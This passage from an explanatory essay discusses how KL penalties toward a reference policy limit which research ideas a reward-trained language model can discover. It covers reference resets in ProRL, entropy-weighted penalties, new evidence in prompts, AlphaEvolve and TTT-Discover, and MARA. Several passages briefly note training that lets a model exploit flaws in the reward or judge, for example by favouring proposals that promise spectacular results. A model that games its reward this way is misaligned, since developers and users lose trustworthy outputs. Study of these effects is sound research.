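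Broad distributions work well in robot control, where a movement is a short list of numbers and a random list is still a movement. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, use a planner that simulates many sequences of movements. Some come from a learned policy, and others come from a distribution that starts out covering the possible movements almost evenly. The planner weights the best sequences by an exponential of their estimated return, and the result becomes the prior for the next version of the learned policy. Moderate KL penalties towards this prior worked better than ignoring it or copying it. Research proposals have no comparable broad distribution, because random text is almost always gibberish.

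A very narrow reference can also disrupt training, even if it gives nothing a probability of zero. When actions are numbers, the reference is often a bell curve around the expert's usual action. The penalty for moving a given distance from the centre is proportional to the inverse square of the curve's width, so making the curve ten times narrower multiplies the penalty by 100. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference whose central actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the curve narrowed, the penalty and the training updates exploded, and the policy learned slowly or not at all. A minimum width would prevent this, just as a floor on probabilities prevents zeros.

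A floor wastes samples and weakens protection. In the chemist's case, 1% of proposals are random combinations, and nearly all of those are useless. The floor also brings back every experiment that experts left out for a good reason, such as those that cause explosions.

### Moving the reference

Developers can also train in rounds, using a frozen copy of the policy from each round as the reference for the next. If every round reached its exact optimum, k rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by k, so an idea that starts with zero probability would stay there. At a β of 0.1, an idea that starts with a probability of 10⁻¹² and has a reward advantage of 1 would rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ after one round, 0.05% after two and 91% after three.

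In real training, the first round would not sample an idea with probability 10⁻¹², so its reward could not make it more likely. Resetting the reference policy between rounds helps when training on other ideas raises that probability. If a one-in-a-million idea uses the same skills as ideas that earn rewards, one round might raise its probability to one in a thousand, which is high enough for the next round to sample it.

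*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how resetting the reference policy worked for NVIDIA's ProRL models. As training went on, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank, even though β was only 0.0001. The researchers reset the reference and the optimiser's state whenever test scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first of their eight runs without a reset, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training recovered and the scores kept rising. The full training took about 16,000 GPU hours.

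It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the resets, because the researchers also added new training data, changed the reward and doubled the number of attempts. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which turns odds of 100 to 1 against an unusual token into about 46 to 1. A temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable. Even with these measures, the ProRL models lost more questions than they gained when Wu and colleagues tested them.

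Instead of moving the whole reference, developers can relax the penalty in selected places. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, did this with a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then rewarded it for correctly adding eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit, and the model was unusually uncertain about exactly those tokens. The researchers multiplied the penalty on each token by a measure of the original model's certainty, raised to a power:

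certainty = 1 − (entropy of the next token) / (highest possible entropy)

If a model splits its probability equally between two of 16 possible symbols, its certainty is 0.75. Raising that certainty to the power of 10 and multiplying the penalty by the result reduces the penalty on that token to about 6% of its normal size. The model trained with this weighted penalty learned the task significantly better than one trained with the standard penalty, which often pulled the important tokens back to their original probabilities.

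For research ideas, the method helps only where experts are unsure. If chemists name palladium 99.99% of the time, the model's certainty is close to 1 and the full penalty applies to iron. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with overconfidence, which is the main worry with an expert-derived reference. In another of their experiments, models trained beforehand on longer numbers started out better but tended to stop improving during reward training, possibly because they made too few early mistakes to explore alternatives.

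Every reset also exposes the system more to errors in the reward. Suppose the judge overrates proposals that promise spectacular results. The first round makes such proposals common, and after the reset they are part of the reference, so the penalty no longer discourages them. After several rounds, the reference may retain little of the experts' caution.

### New evidence in the prompt

A language model's probabilities depend on its prompt, and the KL penalty compares the trained policy with the reference policy on the same prompt. Adding information to the prompt therefore changes the reference policy's probabilities too.

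Suppose a model that reads only a description of a chemical reaction proposes an iron catalyst once in a million attempts. As a routine control, the laboratory runs the reaction without adding a catalyst, and it still works. An analysis finds traces of iron from the steel vessel. Most chemists would then propose iron, and the model might do so 40% of the time once the researchers add this result to the prompt, with no change to the model, the reward or β. Raising that rate to 50% adds only 0.02 nats of divergence, compared with 6.2 nats when starting from one in a million.

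The model could in principle have reached iron without the experiment by generating the result itself. If it wrote such a result once in 400,000 attempts and then proposed iron 40% of the time, it would reach iron this way about once in a million attempts. The experiment supplies the unlikely result, so the model only has to propose iron, which it does 40% of the time. A published paper from another field, a simulation or the output of a program can do the same.

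Giving the model new evidence is the strongest reply to the argument about experts, because it deals with every obstacle at once and keeps the reference's protection against nonsense. A model trained on experts' work learns how they respond to evidence as well as which ideas they favour, whereas the argument treats their verdict as a fixed prior. Experts who never propose iron might do so after seeing the reaction run without a catalyst. Many new research ideas follow a surprising observation, and a system that can run experiments and read the results will keep receiving prompts that its developers never anticipated.

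New evidence can't help if the reference gives iron zero probability on every possible input, as it would if developers had blocked the word. More realistically, the model may copy the way experts explain surprises away. If chemists usually blame strange results on dirty glassware, the model will probably suggest cleaning the glassware. Someone also has to propose the experiment that produces the surprise. A routine control is easy to propose, but an experiment that makes sense only to someone who already doubts the standard theory may be as rare as the idea itself.

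False evidence can widen the system's reach just as well as true evidence. A fabricated paper or a faulty instrument can make a bad idea probable under the reference policy, and the KL penalty then doesn't protect against it.

### Search that builds on earlier results

Some systems create new context by showing the model its best earlier attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of computer programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model reads some of the better programs and writes altered versions, a separate evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back into the population.

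Building up a solution in this way takes far fewer samples than writing it all at once. If a solution needs ten independent changes and the model makes each one 1% of the time, a single attempt contains all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the system finds the changes one at a time and keeps each success, it needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,000 in total. This works only if every change improves the score by itself. The search will usually discard a change that lowers the score, even if a later change would make it useful.

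*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) adds reward training to this kind of search. Its system, TTT-Discover, continues to train an open model with 120 billion parameters on the problem it is trying to solve. It makes 512 attempts in each of 50 steps, and most attempts start from an earlier solution. It chooses that solution with a formula like the one in AlphaGo's search, but values each solution by the best result it has led to instead of the average. The training gives extra weight to the best attempts and applies a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. A run costs about $500.

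In 1955, Erdős posed a problem that asks how small the largest overlap between two sets of numbers can be. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. In a competition to write fast code for graphics processors, TTT-Discover's program took 1,161 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. TTT-Discover failed to beat the records on some other problems, including a second competition of this kind and one of two inequalities in analysis.

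The researchers also removed parts of the system and compared the fastest program that each version found on the same task, using the same number of attempts:

| Starts from earlier solutions | Trains the model | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. Showing the model earlier solutions cut the time by more than 60% without changing its parameters. Adding training then brought another large improvement, because the model was producing better programs to reward. Each version appears to have had only one run, so small differences in the table mean little, but these are large.

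The system also reached solutions that the model could hardly have written out itself. For one of the inequalities, the record-breaking solution is a function with 30,000 steps. The model wrote a program that searched for the step values, starting from random ones. The KL penalty applies to the text of the program, which can be quite ordinary, and not to its output.

But new records don't necessarily require new ideas. The competition's organisers reviewed the fast program and called its strategy "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". A biologist who reviewed the system's method for cleaning up genetic data wrote that it kept the existing approach and added simple improvements. The solution to the Erdős problem is more surprising, because it is asymmetric and AlphaEvolve's was symmetric. However, sampling 25,600 separate attempts from the original model also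 beat AlphaEvolve, with a bound of 0.380906.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say their method needs a reward that reflects small improvements, so it doesn't yet apply to pass-or-fail problems or to problems without an automatic check. Building such a reward takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. For a question such as whether a field should drop one of its basic assumptions, nobody knows how to write such a reward.

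In both systems, the language model still writes the changes, so repeated search can't introduce a step that the model gives zero probability in every context. Proposals from outside the model, such as random edits to a program or suggestions from people or another model, can introduce such a step. Developers can add these proposals to the prompt or train on them directly.

Wu and colleagues measured how unfamiliar another model's solutions can be. They took Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on competition problems and calculated each token's probability under the starting model for ProRL training. On problems that the starting model could solve and a ProRL model couldn't, the typical probability was about 1 in 1.7. On problems that neither could solve, it was about 1 in 9, and it fell to about 1 in 15 after ProRL training. Over 100 tokens, that drop makes a text about 10²³ times less likely. Only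 a few problems fall into these groups, but on them reward training had moved the model further from Claude's solutions.

### Paying more for rare successes

Under a pass-or-fail reward, the exact optimum never lets a rare success overtake a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues fix this by changing the reward. Their method, called MARA, sets a threshold for a good answer and finds the good answer z that is most probable under the reference. It then replaces the reward of every other good answer y with

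r(z) + β × log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

The second term exactly offsets the rarity of y, so the best policy makes all good answers equally probable. If the reference gives z a probability of 1 in 10 and y a probability of 1 in a million, y gets a bonus of 11.5β, which is just 0.0115 when β is 0.001.

In the experiment where a model had to produce 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often, while nearly all the standard runs settled on one. MARA was also tested on a model that designs drug molecules, where it found about 4% more good molecules than the standard method with a moderate threshold for "good", and about 12% more with a stricter one. Results varied considerably between the five runs of each method. The molecules weren't clearly more varied in overall structure, so MARA seems to have found more molecules without finding many new kinds.

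MARA equalises the probabilities of good texts, but many texts can express the same idea. If one idea has a thousand times as many good wordings as another, the best policy will still produce it a thousand times as often. To treat ideas equally, developers would have to group the texts by idea first.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar effect by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If the original reward for success is 1, a success that occurs half the time now receives 2, and one that occurs once in 1,000 attempts receives 1,000. The rare success occurs 500 times less often but receives 500 times the reward, so over many samples training reinforces both equally. The paper argues that the KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and can serve only to keep the policy near the reference.

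A third approach adds an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for outputs the system knows little about. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that a common form of this bonus fails under a KL penalty. This form trains the reward model to give high rewards to whatever the best penalised policy would produce. That policy stays close to the reference, so the bonus favours outputs that are already common, and under the standard penalty it leads to the same policies as no bonus. The paper's replacement bonus depends on the reference probability and favours rarer outputs more strongly. In the paper's experiments on general chat-style training, it usually gave better results than ordinary sampling and produced more outputs that were rare under the reference.

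They also cite a result that the number of samples ordinary sampling needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. The break-even formula helps explain why. A reward advantage of 1 can bring an idea to even odds if its reference probability is at least about exp(−1/β). When β is 0.1, that threshold is about 1 in 22,000, which a training run can sample. When β is 0.001, it is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Lowering β therefore expands the range of ideas the best policy would propose much faster than the range training can find.

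MARA and inverse probability scaling can't supply the missing first sample either, because they change the reward only for outputs the model has produced. They also raise the reward most for the rarest outputs, including mistakes. If a worthless proposal passes MARA's threshold, the optimal policy makes it as probable as the best idea, however improbable it was under the reference policy.

### The case for keeping the anchor

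The strongest argument for staying close to the reference is that most ideas experts never propose are bad. Suppose one in 100,000 of these unusual ideas is good, and a judge approves every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 unusual ideas, it approves the good one and about 1,000 bad ones, so only 0.1% of its approvals are right. If 10% of ordinary expert proposals are good, the same judge approves ten good ones and about one bad one out of every 100, so about 92% of its approvals are right. In this example, a reference that keeps the model near ordinary ideas makes it miss one good idea but avoid about 1,000 bad ones that the judge would have approved.

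The reference also supplies abilities that are unrelated to the choice of idea. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fluency and instruction-following among the things the reference encodes. In GX-Chen and colleagues' work on drugs, staying close to the original model keeps the molecules chemically valid. If a system loses these abilities, its rare ideas are useless because nobody can read the text or make the molecules.

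Weakening the KL penalty calls for some caution. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove the penalty, reverse its direction or reduce it gradually. It concludes that these changes can increase the number of problems a model solves in many attempts, but often make training unstable, encourage the model to exploit the reward, or lower its accuracy in a single attempt. *Scaling Up RL* notes that researchers who recommend dropping the penalty often start from models without any fine-tuning. Its own starting model could already reason coherently, and a small penalty helped keep training stable and outputs varied. An expert-derived policy has also been carefully trained before the rewards begin, so it would probably benefit from a small penalty too.

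But a stronger penalty doesn't preserve everything worth keeping, so a developer who raises β, the penalty's strength, to protect unusual approaches may still lose them. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence in both directions while training with different values of β. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence, which the penalty measures. The forward divergence, which grows when a policy stops doing things the reference does, fell much more slowly. The model stayed close to part of the reference but dropped other useful lines of reasoning, and its performance suffered.

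How far to loosen the anchor depends mostly on how well developers can check the results. If the judge in the example could run three independent checks, each with a 1% error rate, it would approve the one good unusual idea and an average of 0.1 bad ones, so about 91% of its approvals would be right. Proof assistants and timing tests for computer code are close to that reliable, which is why wide searches work well there. Three language models trained on the same papers are unlikely to make independent errors, and for most research proposals, doing the experiment is the only truly independent check.
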